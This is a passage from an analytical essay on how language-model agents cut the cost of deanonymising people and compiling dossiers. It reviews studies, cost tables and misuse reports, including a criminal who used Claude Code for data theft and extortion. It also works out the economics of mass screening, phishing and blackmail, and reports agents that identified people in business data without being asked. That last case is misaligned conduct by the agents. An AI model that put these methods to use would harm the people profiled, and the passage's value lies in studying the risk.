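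In the same study, an agent identified fewer people from conversations with chatbots. It identified one person from 30 conversations that touched on private matters. The researchers could confirm that name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew.

An agent can also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues wrote pairs of small tables, one of them anonymous, that had exactly one person in common. They then asked agents ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. A company could therefore identify an anonymous customer unintentionally while analysing its sales.

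A chatbot company can compare anonymous conversations with those of its known users. Some customers pay an intermediary to pass on their questions without their names. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content could still identify them. They compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users using embeddings, much like the search stage described above, and no costly reasoning. They set the threshold for a match so that the system wrongly recognised 10% of the users it had never seen. At that threshold, it correctly linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of the users of a general chatbot.

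The second figure is weak evidence of a practical threat. If there were as many unknown users as known ones, the system would wrongly recognise as many general users as it correctly linked, so at least half of its identifications would be wrong. For the programmers, at most 83% to 88% would be right. Programmers may be easier to recognise because they keep returning to the same project.

### Anonymous reviewers

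Scientific journals and conferences often hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Identifying one of them is easier than identifying someone on the open web, because they probably belong to a small field and may have submitted a paper to the same conference. After a software fault exposed the names of authors and reviewers at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, there were reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers, according to Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*.

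Wang and Luo tried to link anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own papers. They removed the names from 298 published, signed reviews and compared each review with a median of 414 papers in the same broad research area. Their system ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews, and for 56.4% when a stronger model did the final ranking. Random ranking would put it first 0.5% of the time. As in most of these tests, the right answer was always in the pool. Reviewers who sign their reviews also have no reason to disguise themselves.

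Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, searched really anonymous ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 for others by the same reviewer. They asked nine volunteers whether the system had found their own reviews. The test covered only 25 cases. At least one of the top five results was right in seven cases (28%), and at least one of the top 20 was right in eleven (44%). Each search cost about $5 for five runs. The system linked reviews only to other reviews, so an attacker would still have to find out who wrote them.

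Academics who submit papers anonymously may also be at risk of being identified. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed a model the title and abstract of a paper and asked which of five researchers had written it. Qwen2.5-72B, an older, freely available model, chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Gloire and Mitra present this as a nearly fourfold improvement over 20 graduate researchers, who scored 11%, but people who did worse than chance are a poor baseline. The task became much easier when the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, so much of the model's success probably came from matching the paper's topic to each researcher's usual work.

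## Compiling dossiers on named people

Nearly everyone uses their real name somewhere. The woman on the forum uses hers at the hospital and when she talks to the local paper, so an intruder can investigate her without seeing her forum comments. He might also have learned her name by linking accounts, as Lermen and colleagues did. Either way, he knows who she is, but the facts about her are scattered across websites that other people run, along with facts about other people with the same name.

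### How harmless facts combine

Suppose a hospital's newsletter thanks an employee for running the weekend night shift. The local paper covers a street party and pictures her outside the house she has just bought. A charity's page quotes her on living alone since her daughter left for university. None of these pages would trouble her much by itself, but together they show which house is hers and suggest that it is empty on Saturday nights.

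This is *aggregation*, or the mosaic effect, in which facts from several sources together reveal something that none of them contains. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) notes that American courts have applied a "mosaic theory" to police surveillance, under which following someone's movements for a long time can count as a search even if anyone could have observed each movement.

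Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, describe a volunteer whose public social media account was about hobbies and had no sensitive posts. The posts came from cafes near the volunteer's workplace on some days and from another city at weekends, and many were about expensive restaurants. An agent used these details to infer the weekly commute, where the family home was, and roughly how much the volunteer had to spend. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked.

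Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive they found different kinds of information. Participants rated facts that can be inferred only by combining texts as significantly more invasive than facts inferred from a single text. But they disagreed widely on whether investigating public information invades privacy. Some people apparently object to the combined facts but not to gathering the public information behind them, much as the majority in *Reporters Committee* objected to the compiled rap sheet but not to the court records it drew on.

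The opportunities for aggregation grow faster than the number of facts. A record of *n* facts contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, so 15 facts make 105 pairs and 96 facts make 4,560. Almost all of the pairs reveal nothing, and few people would have the patience to look for the exceptions.

A conclusion drawn from several facts is also less reliable than each fact alone. If a conclusion needs *k* facts to be right, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the conclusion is right with probability *p*^*k*. At 93% accuracy, a conclusion that needs three facts is right about 80% of the time, so a burglar who combined the newsletter, the newspaper and the charity to infer that a house was empty would be wrong about one time in five.

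### Researchers and volunteers for under $3 each

Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation. It searches the web, skips results that look irrelevant or repetitive, and reads the rest in full. It then adds, corrects or deletes facts in a record, and bases its next searches on the gaps that remain.

They tried it on 30 consenting researchers, chosen at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference. People checked every fact and removed duplicates. Human experts investigated the same researchers for comparison. The table gives averages per person.

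| Investigator | Facts recorded | Facts correct | Web pages cited | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 12.8 | 21 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 13.9 | 14 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 11.9 | 5 |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 14.6 | 18 |

Each profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without web access, the models produced almost no correct facts about these people, so the profiles could not have come from training data alone.

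Chen and colleagues based their conclusion that the agent surpasses human experts on a comparison that was hardly fair. The experts cited slightly more pages than the agent but recorded only about one fact per page, while the agent with Gemini recorded between seven and eight. A person would have to find and record a fact every 11 seconds to write down 96 in 18 minutes. Someone who wants to know where a researcher lives would also be unlikely to list every award on the researcher's homepage. The gap may therefore reflect how much each side wrote down more than how much each could find.

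Many of the agent's facts were of that kind. The largest categories were the researchers' accomplishments and online presence, which academics publish on purpose. The count also doesn't measure effort, since nobody knows what the experts would have found in a full day.

Using the agent instead of a person saves an intruder proportionally more per correct fact than per profile. Eighteen minutes of a person's work at Prolific's rate of $17.14 an hour costs $5.21, less than twice the price of the agent's profile. Each correct fact costs 3 cents with the agent, about a tenth of the 34 cents it costs with a person. Experts would charge more than people on Prolific, which would widen both gaps.

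Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because they are also unusually easy to investigate. They therefore also ran the agent, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers with different backgrounds, occupations and ages, although about half of the study's participants were scholars. It took six minutes and found an average of 68 facts about each. The volunteers checked these facts and judged 92% of them correct.

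That is surprisingly high, because the same model scored only 79% on the well-documented researchers. The volunteers may have been more lenient than the people who checked the first set. They knew the truth about their own lives, but they could easily have accepted a vague statement about their interests as correct. They also judged only 70% of the web pages to be right, compared with nearly 100% for the researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the higher accuracy of the facts.

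### Private investigators and an agent

Paleka and colleagues ran a better comparison, in which people and an agent answered the same questions. Their agent writes a dossier on a named person using only sources that anyone can query online. They report that it matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost.

Antipov (2026) gives details of the test in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The researchers hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent received 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family ties, romantic relationships and place of residence. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

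| Investigator | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators managed to answer. This result is much stronger than a count of facts, because the agent and the investigators were looking for the same information, and someone had decided in advance that it was worth knowing.

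The test had only seven volunteers, with about 13 questions each, so one person with an unusually open or private family could shift the scores by several points. According to Antipov, the investigators were also more limited than in their normal work because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. But they were allowed to use AI, so the test may understate how much AI saves compared with people who work without it.

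The cost ratio of 18 passes the tenfold test that Bankston and Soltani proposed for surveillance, but it depends on professional wages. At Prolific's rate, four hours of work would cost about $68, only four times as much as the agent. That comparison holds only if untrained people could answer questions about strangers' love lives as well as licensed investigators, which is doubtful.

The comparison also covers only the level of success the investigators had reached when they stopped. They probably found the easy answers early, and their last hour may have added little. If so, someone who wanted only the easy answers could have paid them for less time, and the agent's advantage at that level might be larger or smaller than 18 times.

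### Dossiers that volunteers read about themselves

In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. Antipov reports that the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

Some of what the agent found was as private as the affair in the Enron emails. Paleka and colleagues describe a volunteer whose current relationship seemed to go back to 2017, although he had been with an earlier partner from 2017 to 2019. The overlap "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden", the volunteer said. The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. It connected a third to her father, a colonel, although she said neither of them had ever written publicly about the connection.

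About 80% of the 89 volunteers saw at least one fact in their dossiers that they thought would have been extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprises was 11. On average, they rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10.

The 82% score is an opinion of a long document, not the share of its statements that were true. Volunteers know their own lives best, which gives these ratings an advantage over studies in which researchers checked guesses against the same texts the model had read. But a dossier may contain details about a relative's past that the volunteers don't know, and one impressive discovery can make the rest look more accurate. Antipov also describes a more detailed check of 20 dossiers, which found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

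Even so, 97% of the volunteers found at least one error. This is about what one should expect. If a share *e* of all statements are false, and mistakes are independent, the chance that a dossier with *n* statements contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

At an error rate of 3%, a dossier of 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error, and a 12,800-word dossier surely contains more statements than that. A dossier can therefore be mostly right and still be unsafe to act on.

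Some errors were harmless, as when the agent identified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating his achievements, which he thought could end someone's career. A Chinese account of the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), reports that 13% of the false statements examined were judged capable of serious harm. A dossier of 300 statements would contain about nine false ones, of which on average one could do serious damage. An employer who ordered dossiers on all job applicants would probably not recognise that statement among the 291 true ones.

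About 27% of the volunteers who completed the questionnaire thought the true statements could seriously harm them or people close to them. This share could be misleading, because about 50 of the roughly 140 people investigated did not complete it. The figure for the whole group would be about 17% if none of those 50 foresaw serious harm, and about 54% if all of them did.

People with the most to hide are also unlikely to volunteer. A woman who has moved away from a violent husband would have good reason to refuse, and an accurate dossier could harm her more than it would harm anyone in the study. But volunteers may have more about them online than the average person, which would make the agent look more capable than it is. The dossiers also included relatives who had not volunteered. One described how a volunteer's father had vanished from the family home, and another mentioned a relative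 in a psychiatric institution.

Volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times the price of the dossier. Most of the volunteers had presumably never investigated anyone, so their answers are guesses. They may also have counted the time needed to write 12,800 words, which an investigator could avoid by handing over two pages of notes.

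The test with private investigators offers a rough check on this estimate. In that test, $16 spent on the agent replaced about four hours of professional work. At that rate, $100 would replace about 25 hours. Returns diminish for both people and agents, so the agreement may be partly luck, but 30 hours is at least plausible.

### Why depth costs so much

Inferring a few attributes from text that someone has already collected costs a fraction of a cent per person, while compiling a full dossier costs more than 100,000 times as much.

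| Work | Cost per person | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes from collected text, GPT-6 Luna | $0.00065 | $650 |
| Chen and colleagues' profile | up to $3 | up to $3 million |
| Paleka and colleagues' agent, 55% of questions | $16 | $16 million |
| The same agent, 78% of questions | $70 | $70 million |
| Full dossier | about $100 | about $100 million |
| Thirty hours of an investigator's time | $2,160 | $2.2 billion |

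One reason for the difference is that the agent finds the obvious facts first. The test with investigators had an average of 12.6 questions per volunteer. The agent answered about seven of them correctly for $16, or $2.30 each. Another $54 brought only about three more correct answers, at $19 each. These later answers cost eight times as much as the early ones, but still less than half the investigators' average of $41 per answer.

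Providers add to this by charging again for earlier pages at each step of a long task. In the earlier example, opening 20 pages one at a time cost $2.10. At the same rates, opening 141 pages would cost $100, almost 48 times as much for seven times as many pages. Caching reduces the bill, and so does replacing each page with a short extract, as Chen and colleagues' agent did. But the extract may leave out a detail that would have mattered 50 pages later.

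An agent must also check what it finds, ruling out namesakes and deciding between sources that disagree. 爱范儿 describes an experiment in which Paleka and colleagues planted false details about one volunteer online, including thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring his tracks. The girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and checking on her raised the agent's spending by 5%, or about $5 on a $100 dossier.

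An intruder has to research each victim separately. He can reuse labelling instructions or a pool of profiles, but what an agent learns about one person's family doesn't help it investigate a stranger, so the thousandth dossier costs about as much as the first.

Language models also save less money over human labour when compiling dossiers than when labelling text in bulk. The cheapest model labelled posts for about 1/3,200 of what people on Prolific would charge, and GPT-4 inferred attributes for about 1/100 of what the researchers' own time would have cost. Using a model to answer intrusive questions about named people costs 1/18 as much as using investigators, even though investigators earn four times as much as people on Prolific.

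The price of investigating someone to a given depth will probably fall. The agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 565,000 tokens per researcher. GPT-6 Luna could process that many for at most 28 cents, the price if all of them were billed as output, plus web search fees. It is less certain that a cheap model could do the work of the $100 agent, because a long investigation gives it many more chances to mistake someone else for the target.

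For now, most intruders would do better to investigate more people than to investigate each one thoroughly. Someone with $1 million could buy 10,000 full dossiers or 62,500 investigations at $16 each. An intruder who doesn't care whom he learns about gets seven answers by spending $16 on a new person, but only three more by spending another $54 on someone he has already investigated.

Advertisers may need even less detail. Chen and colleagues asked their volunteers to choose among suggested jobs, products and headlines without knowing how each had been made. Suggestions based on the agent's profiles won 87% to 90% of the choices against suggestions made with no knowledge of the person, but only 70% to 80% against those based on an ordinary web search by a reasoning model. A shallow search therefore seems to have provided a good part of the commercial value.

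An intruder might also buy $3 profiles of a million people, then $100 dossiers on the most promising 1%. This would cost $4 million, compared with $100 million for full dossiers on everyone. The method suits a fraudster looking for wealthy victims, since a job title and an address give some idea of a person's money. It is less useful to a blackmailer, because a hidden affair rarely shows in a shallow profile, so he would have to buy full dossiers without knowing whom to choose. If one dossier in 50 contained a secret that someone would pay to keep, each such secret would cost him $5,000 to find.

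A government that already has the names of 1,000 critics, or a company that knows which 1,000 employees signed a petition, could compile a dossier on each of them for $100,000. For the same money, human investigators spending 30 hours on each person would cover 46 people.

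## When a mass operation becomes feasible

Someone who already has a list of 1,000 names can start investigating them. An intruder who wants to know which of a million strangers have a certain illness, debt or opinion must first examine all of them. He has to get their text, read it, check the results and then act on them. Language models have made the reading cheap. The fourth premise is that the cost of reading was what stopped him, and this is true only if he could already afford the other steps.

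### Screening a million people

Suppose an intruder searches the posts of one million people for a trait that one person in 1,000 has. Running a model on each person's posts costs 4 cents. The model correctly flags 90% of the people with the trait and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore finds 900 of the 1,000 people who have the trait, but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 who don't. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

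The model is right about 99% of the million people, but those without the trait outnumber those with it by 999 to one.

Having a language model read everyone costs $40,000. If a person then spends five minutes checking each flag at $20 an hour, that adds about $18,000, so each of the 900 real finds costs about $65. Paying people to read everyone would cost about $4.3 million at the rate Staab and colleagues calculated for their own labour. A list that is 92% wrong can therefore be very useful to an intruder, because it cuts the number of people he must check by hand from a million to under 11,000.

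Staab and colleagues paid four cents per profile in 2023, and that price is still realistic for long records. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) reports the cost of inferring personal traits from about 4,000 records of requests that AI assistants sent to outside tools. Each record was roughly 40,000 to 55,000 tokens long and cost 1.2 cents with the cheapest of four models, 3.9 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and 28 cents with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost over 20 times as much as the cheapest model, but its guesses were right only slightly more often, 28% of the time compared with 26%.

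The checks may be a weaker part of the plan, because a checker who sees the same misleading post as the model may make the same mistake. If checkers wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags and wrongly dismiss 5% of the true ones, the final list has 855 people with the trait and 500 without it. If checkers earned the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, the checks would cost $45,000, more than having the model read a million people's posts.

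### Buying the text

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, charges developers half a cent for each post they retrieve and one cent for each user profile. If the intruder buys one profile and 50 posts per person, he pays $260,000 for the million people, more than six times the cost of reading the posts. The gap is wider for long histories. If the woman on the forum had posted her 3,000 comments on X, retrieving them would cost $15, and GPT-6 Luna could read them for 2.4 cents. X also limits customers who pay by use to 3 million posts a month, so collecting 50 million would take 17 months unless the intruder moved to an enterprise plan.

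Reddit was much cheaper. In 2023 it began charging developers 24 cents per 1,000 requests, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing*. If each request returned 100 comments, the woman's whole history would have cost less than a cent. But Reddit is now restricting automated access. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes staff announcements that RSS feeds, which programs can use to collect new posts, will end on 13 November 2026. Staff blamed "large-scale scraping and automated abuse". Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps in January 2027 and end the remaining public access for outside programs in March. By October, 14,000 apps had registered, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Reddit is also generally requiring people to log in to its website, although the homepage will stay open to everyone, according to Fischer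 (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

These limits protect new posts better than old ones. Lermen and colleagues used publicly available comment archives for their tests on split Reddit histories, and Reddit can't take back copies that other people hold.

Reading used to be the main expense for intruders who don't have to buy the text. A chatbot company already has its users' conversations, an employer has its staff's email, and a thief has the text he stole.

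An intruder may also be able to buy the facts themselves. Sherman and colleagues (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel*, bought records about named service members for as little as 12 cents each. They found that brokers had no consistent way to establish who their customers were. Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members’ Data for Pennies, Study Finds* reports that one set included contact details and a checklist of health conditions for some 15,000 people, and that the highest price was 32 cents. Axios' 2023 report on the study mentions prices as low as one cent per name.

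All 15,000 records would cost $4,800 at 32 cents each. It makes no sense for an intruder to spend $58,000 inferring a trait from people's posts if a broker's checklist already includes it.

### Acting on the results

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a fraudulent email tailored to a person using their public social media data at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on such emails about as often as on those written by human experts. A fraudster could write to all 10,890 flagged people for at most $44, so he has no reason to spend $18,000 checking them first.

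The fraudster may not need the screening either. Emailing all million people would cost at most $4,000, a tenth of the price of reading everyone's posts, and would reach all 1,000 people with the trait. Screening saves him money only if each misdirected email loses him more than about 3.6 cents on top of the price of sending it, for instance because complaints get his accounts blocked. The need to read posts was therefore never much of an obstacle to crude bulk fraud.

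Extortion takes more work, because someone has to threaten each victim, negotiate and collect the money. Enforcement by a state can cost even more. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays companies for *skip tracing*, finding people whose whereabouts are unknown. The Intercept (2025) reports that ICE may target up to 1.5 million immigrants this way. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that 13 companies hold the contracts, which could be worth $1.2 billion in total. If ICE spent all of that on tracing 1.5 million people, it would pay $800 per person.

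That figure is a maximum, and the first ten companies had received just over $1 million by December 2025, according to The Intercept. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* reports that an earlier plan allowed $180 million, or $120 per person. That plan included physical surveillance to verify addresses, which a language model can't do. ICE has also paid a company that sells AI agents for skip tracing, but 404 Media puts those payments in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small part of what ICE plans to spend on finding people.

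The table adds these costs to the example of a million people. The intruder either has the text already or buys it from X, and he either emails the 900 people he finds or spends $800 on each of them.

| Text | Action | Total with a model | Total with human readers | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already held | Email | $58,000 | $4.3 million | 74 |
| Bought from X | Email | $318,000 | $4.56 million | 14 |
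| Already held | $800 per person | $778,000 | $5.02 million | 6.5 |
| Bought from X | $800 per person | $1.04 million | $5.28 million | 5.1 |

The last two operations fail the tenfold test that Bankston and Soltani proposed for surveillance, because cheaper reading does not reduce the cost of acting. At $120 per person, both would pass. But the ratio can be misleading, because the model saves the same $4.2 million in every row. An agency with $1.1 million could afford any of these operations, but only with a model.

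Further price cuts would matter much less. Using GPT-6 Luna to read a million short histories would reduce the cost of reading them from $40,000 to about $650, but the second total in the table would fall only from $318,000 to $279,000.

### Why it pays to give up

An intruder can improve a poor list by ignoring all but the model's most confident answers. The earlier formula for precision, rearranged, shows how selective he must be. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, a precision of *p* requires

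*r*/*f* = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *b*)/*b*).

If one person in 1,000 has a trait, a model must flag people with the trait at about 9,000 times the rate of people without it to reach 90% precision. The model in the example flags them at only 90 times the rate.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers recall to 30% and the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000. The model then flags 300 people correctly and about 100 wrongly, so precision rises from 8.3% to 75%. Checking the 400 flags costs only about $670, but the intruder still pays $40,000 to read everyone, so each person he correctly identifies costs $136 instead of $65. The looser threshold is better for an intruder who can hire checkers cheaply, while the stricter one suits an intruder who can't check his results or can't tolerate mistakes.

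*Whisper Leak* (2025) gives an example with an even lower base rate. An eavesdropper who can't read someone's encrypted conversation with a chatbot guesses its topic from the size and timing of the data. The researchers projected how well this would work if one conversation in 10,000 were about the sensitive topic. For 17 chatbot models, the projected precision was 100%, provided the eavesdropper settled for finding 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic. These projections are fragile, because for an eavesdropper who finds 5%, a single false alarm in every 200,000 ordinary conversations would halve the precision.

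Abstaining helps in the same way when an intruder tries to put names to pseudonymous accounts. In the web-search test on 338 Hacker News users, the agent gave no name in 86 cases. If it had guessed wrong in all 86, its precision would have been 67% instead of 90%.

All 338 of those people had LinkedIn profiles, but many pseudonymous users have no public page that an agent could find. Lermen and colleagues write the share of users who can be matched as π and calculate precision as

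precision(π) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

The true positive rate (TPR) is recall among the people who can be matched. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of those people to whom the attack gives the wrong name. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unmatchable people to whom it gives any name, which is always wrong.

The Hacker News agent named the right person for 67% of users and the wrong person for 7.4%. Suppose it also named someone for 7.4% of the users who can't be matched. Its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, would be 90% if everyone could be matched, 82% if half could, 47% if a tenth could and 8% if one in a hundred could.

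Lermen and colleagues report a much better result in tests on split Reddit histories. They calculate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find at least 9% of the users with matches at 90% precision. They estimated the error rates from 5,000 users with a match and 5,000 without. But at that base rate, 90% precision allows only about one wrong name per million users without a match, and a test on 5,000 people cannot measure a rate that low. If the attack wrongly named six in every 10,000 such users, the test would still show no errors about one time in 20, and precision would be about 1.5%. The result is good evidence that abstaining removes most wrong names, but weak evidence that an attacker could trust the remaining names when matches are that rare.

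### What each intruder can tolerate

The last column of the table applies the earlier break-even formula, *c*/(*g* + *c*), to the gain *g* and loss *c* in the columns before it. The gains are invented, but the losses mostly follow from the costs above.

| Intruder | Gain from a right answer | Loss from a wrong one | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who sends emails | $1 | $0.004 | 0.4% |
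| Shop that posts leaflets | $5 | $0.50 | 9% |
| Extortionist who spends an hour on each victim | $50 | $17 | 25% |
| State that pays to trace each person | $1,600 | $800 | 33% |
| State that adds names to a watchlist | $1,600 | $1 | 0.06% |

The fraudster and the state with the watchlist could both act on the unchecked list from the example, even at 8.3% precision. The extortionist would have to check the flags or raise the threshold.

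The state that traces people has an even stronger reason to check. Pursuing all 10,890 flagged people at $800 each would cost $8.7 million, or about $9,700 for each person who has the trait. Spending $18,000 on checks first would save almost $8 million. ICE's contracts offer bonuses for accuracy as well as speed, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites *WIRED*. But the incentive to check disappears when the first step is something cheap, such as refusing a visa or searching someone at the border.

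A company can tolerate many mistakes if other people suffer the consequences, as when the employer in the earlier example rejects applicants wrongly labelled as heavy drinkers. Chen and colleagues reported a price of under $3 per profile, so such an employer could investigate 10,000 applicants for less than $30,000.

A stalker is looking for one particular person, so being able to screen a million people doesn't help him. He might pay $100 for a dossier, or about $2,100 to have GPT-6 Luna read the histories of 89,000 accounts, one of which may be his victim's. He can tolerate many wrong leads because he knows her well enough to check them himself. Low recall is a bigger problem, because at the 45% recall projected for a million accounts, he would fail to find her more often than not. The price matters less to him than to the others, since he might have read the posts himself if he had known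 which account was hers.

None of these thresholds includes the harm to people who are wrongly flagged, and the unchecked list contains 11 of them for every person who has the trait. People wrongly flagged as pregnant may get some irrelevant advertisements, whereas a search for people who insulted the president under a nickname makes suspects of 9,990 innocent people.

If the Hacker News agent made a million attempts at the same rate of wrong names, it would attribute posts to about 74,000 people who did not write them. Lermen and colleagues did not act on the names, so their test can't show what would happen to the people accused. Those people might find it hard to prove that they did not write the anonymous posts.

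### Was everyone profiled already?

Much of this evidence could support the view that little has changed. In 2014, Gizmodo was already citing Bankston and Soltani's figures to highlight how cheaply police could track a phone. In 2023, brokers were selling data on named people's health conditions for pennies. A government that can track phones cheaply and buy data from brokers has little need to read forum posts.

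This objection is right about facts that companies and governments already keep as structured records, such as addresses, phone locations and some diagnoses. It also weakens the usual reply that ordinary people were never worth the trouble, since being of little interest doesn't protect people when collecting facts about them is automatic. The 15,000 people on the broker's health checklist were presumably mostly ordinary, and somebody had still compiled their conditions for sale.

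The reply is more convincing for text. A broker can sell only what someone has recorded in a form that buyers can search, and the forum user's argument with her sister or her opinion of her employer is unlikely to have been recorded that way. She also wrote about them under a nickname, so a broker who has her name still can't connect the posts to her. Turning the posts into a table is not enough to make that connection. Lermen and colleagues had a model convert Hacker News posts into attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, but the 2008 Netflix method still identified almost nobody from them.

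Cheap automated reading is also more dangerous because brokers sell personal records cheaply. An intruder can buy a nurse's address for pennies, but only if he knows her name. If an agent can find her name from her forum posts for a few dollars, he can get her address starting from only her forum account.

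## Who is known to be using models this way

An agent that can find someone's home address from a forum nickname for a few dollars is dangerous only if somebody uses it. The first half of the fifth premise is that some actors want to use such agents. By late 2026 there was good evidence that they do, but much of it concerns people who only asked a chatbot for help. We often don't know whether they went on to run an operation or whether anyone was harmed.

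### Criminals with stolen data

The best-documented criminal case appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A hacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care, government and religious institutions, and to extort money from them. According to the Japan Times (2025), the attacks took place within about a month, the stolen data included health and financial records, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

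Anthropic found that the hacker also used Claude to go through the victims' financial data and work out how much to demand. So a criminal was already doing for money much of what Carlini and colleagues tested on the Enron emails. But the known demands went to organisations, whereas those researchers feared tailored blackmail of ordinary people. It is unclear how much the victims paid.

The wages of human readers can hardly have held this hacker back. A payment of $75,000 would buy almost 4,400 hours of reading at Prolific's rate. Even if only one victim in ten paid, that would cover 11 weeks of full-time reading per victim. But a criminal can't advertise for readers on Prolific, and every accomplice may want a share of the money or talk to the police. The model may have helped the hacker more by reducing risk and time than by saving wages, and estimates based on hourly pay leave out that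 benefit.

The fraud chapter of Anthropic's report describes a criminal who used Claude to analyse logs from data-stealing malware. This case is closer to a bulk attack on ordinary people, because such malware often infects home computers. But analysing the logs is only a step towards robbing someone, and it's not known how many people lost money as a result. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), a summary of the report, also lists profiling among the criminal uses.

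### Accounts linked to foreign governments

OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts that it connected with surveillance by China, including some whose users wanted help building or selling monitoring systems. GBH (2025) describes an operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. Its operators used OpenAI's models to debug code and write descriptions for sales pitches. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably also from China, whose user got help designing social-media monitoring systems.

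Other users came closer to having a model read text for them. According to IT Brew (2025), accounts linked to Chinese government entities tried to use ChatGPT for large-scale monitoring, including analysing datasets collected from social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an influence campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format them for worksheets, a very simple form of labelling. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* mentions a small set of accounts, probably also from China, that asked for information about people in the United States.

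These cases are good evidence that people working for a state want cheap monitoring, but weak evidence that they achieved it with a language model. OpenAI can see what users ask for but often not what they do with the answers. The sales pitches are also unreliable, because companies that sell surveillance tools have an incentive to exaggerate what their tools can do.

Google has found government-backed groups using its Gemini models to investigate particular people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a North Korean group that profiled high-value targets and usually poses as corporate recruiters to attack defence companies. A Chinese group compiled detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack anyone directly as a result of this research, but the group included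 similar Pakistani targets in its campaign shortly afterwards.

Practical obscurity never protected employees of defence companies much, because they were always worth an intelligence officer's time. The woman on the forum would become a target only if the same groups began to investigate people of no particular importance to them, and Google's findings don't show that they have.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

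American procurement records show more clearly what a government has deployed. The table lists contracts under which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays companies to watch social media or find people. It includes the skip-tracing contracts from the earlier cost comparison.

| Contract | Most it could cost | What ICE is buying |
|---|---|---|
| Zignal Labs software | $5.7 million | Automated monitoring of social media |
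| Amivero | $8.2 million | Staff and services to monitor posts about ICE |
| Palantir's ImmigrationOS | $30 million | A system for tracking and targeting immigrants |
| Skip tracing, 13 companies | $1.2 billion | Finding people whose whereabouts are unknown |

The first two contracts, which pay for monitoring what people write, together come to about $14 million. That is less than one eightieth of what ICE could spend on skip tracing (finding out where people are). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a *Politico* report that the agency was looking to spend over $300 million on surveillance technology, including social-media monitoring, face recognition and licence-plate readers.

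According to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025), the Zignal contract runs for five years, and the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use the software. The software is claimed to process more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

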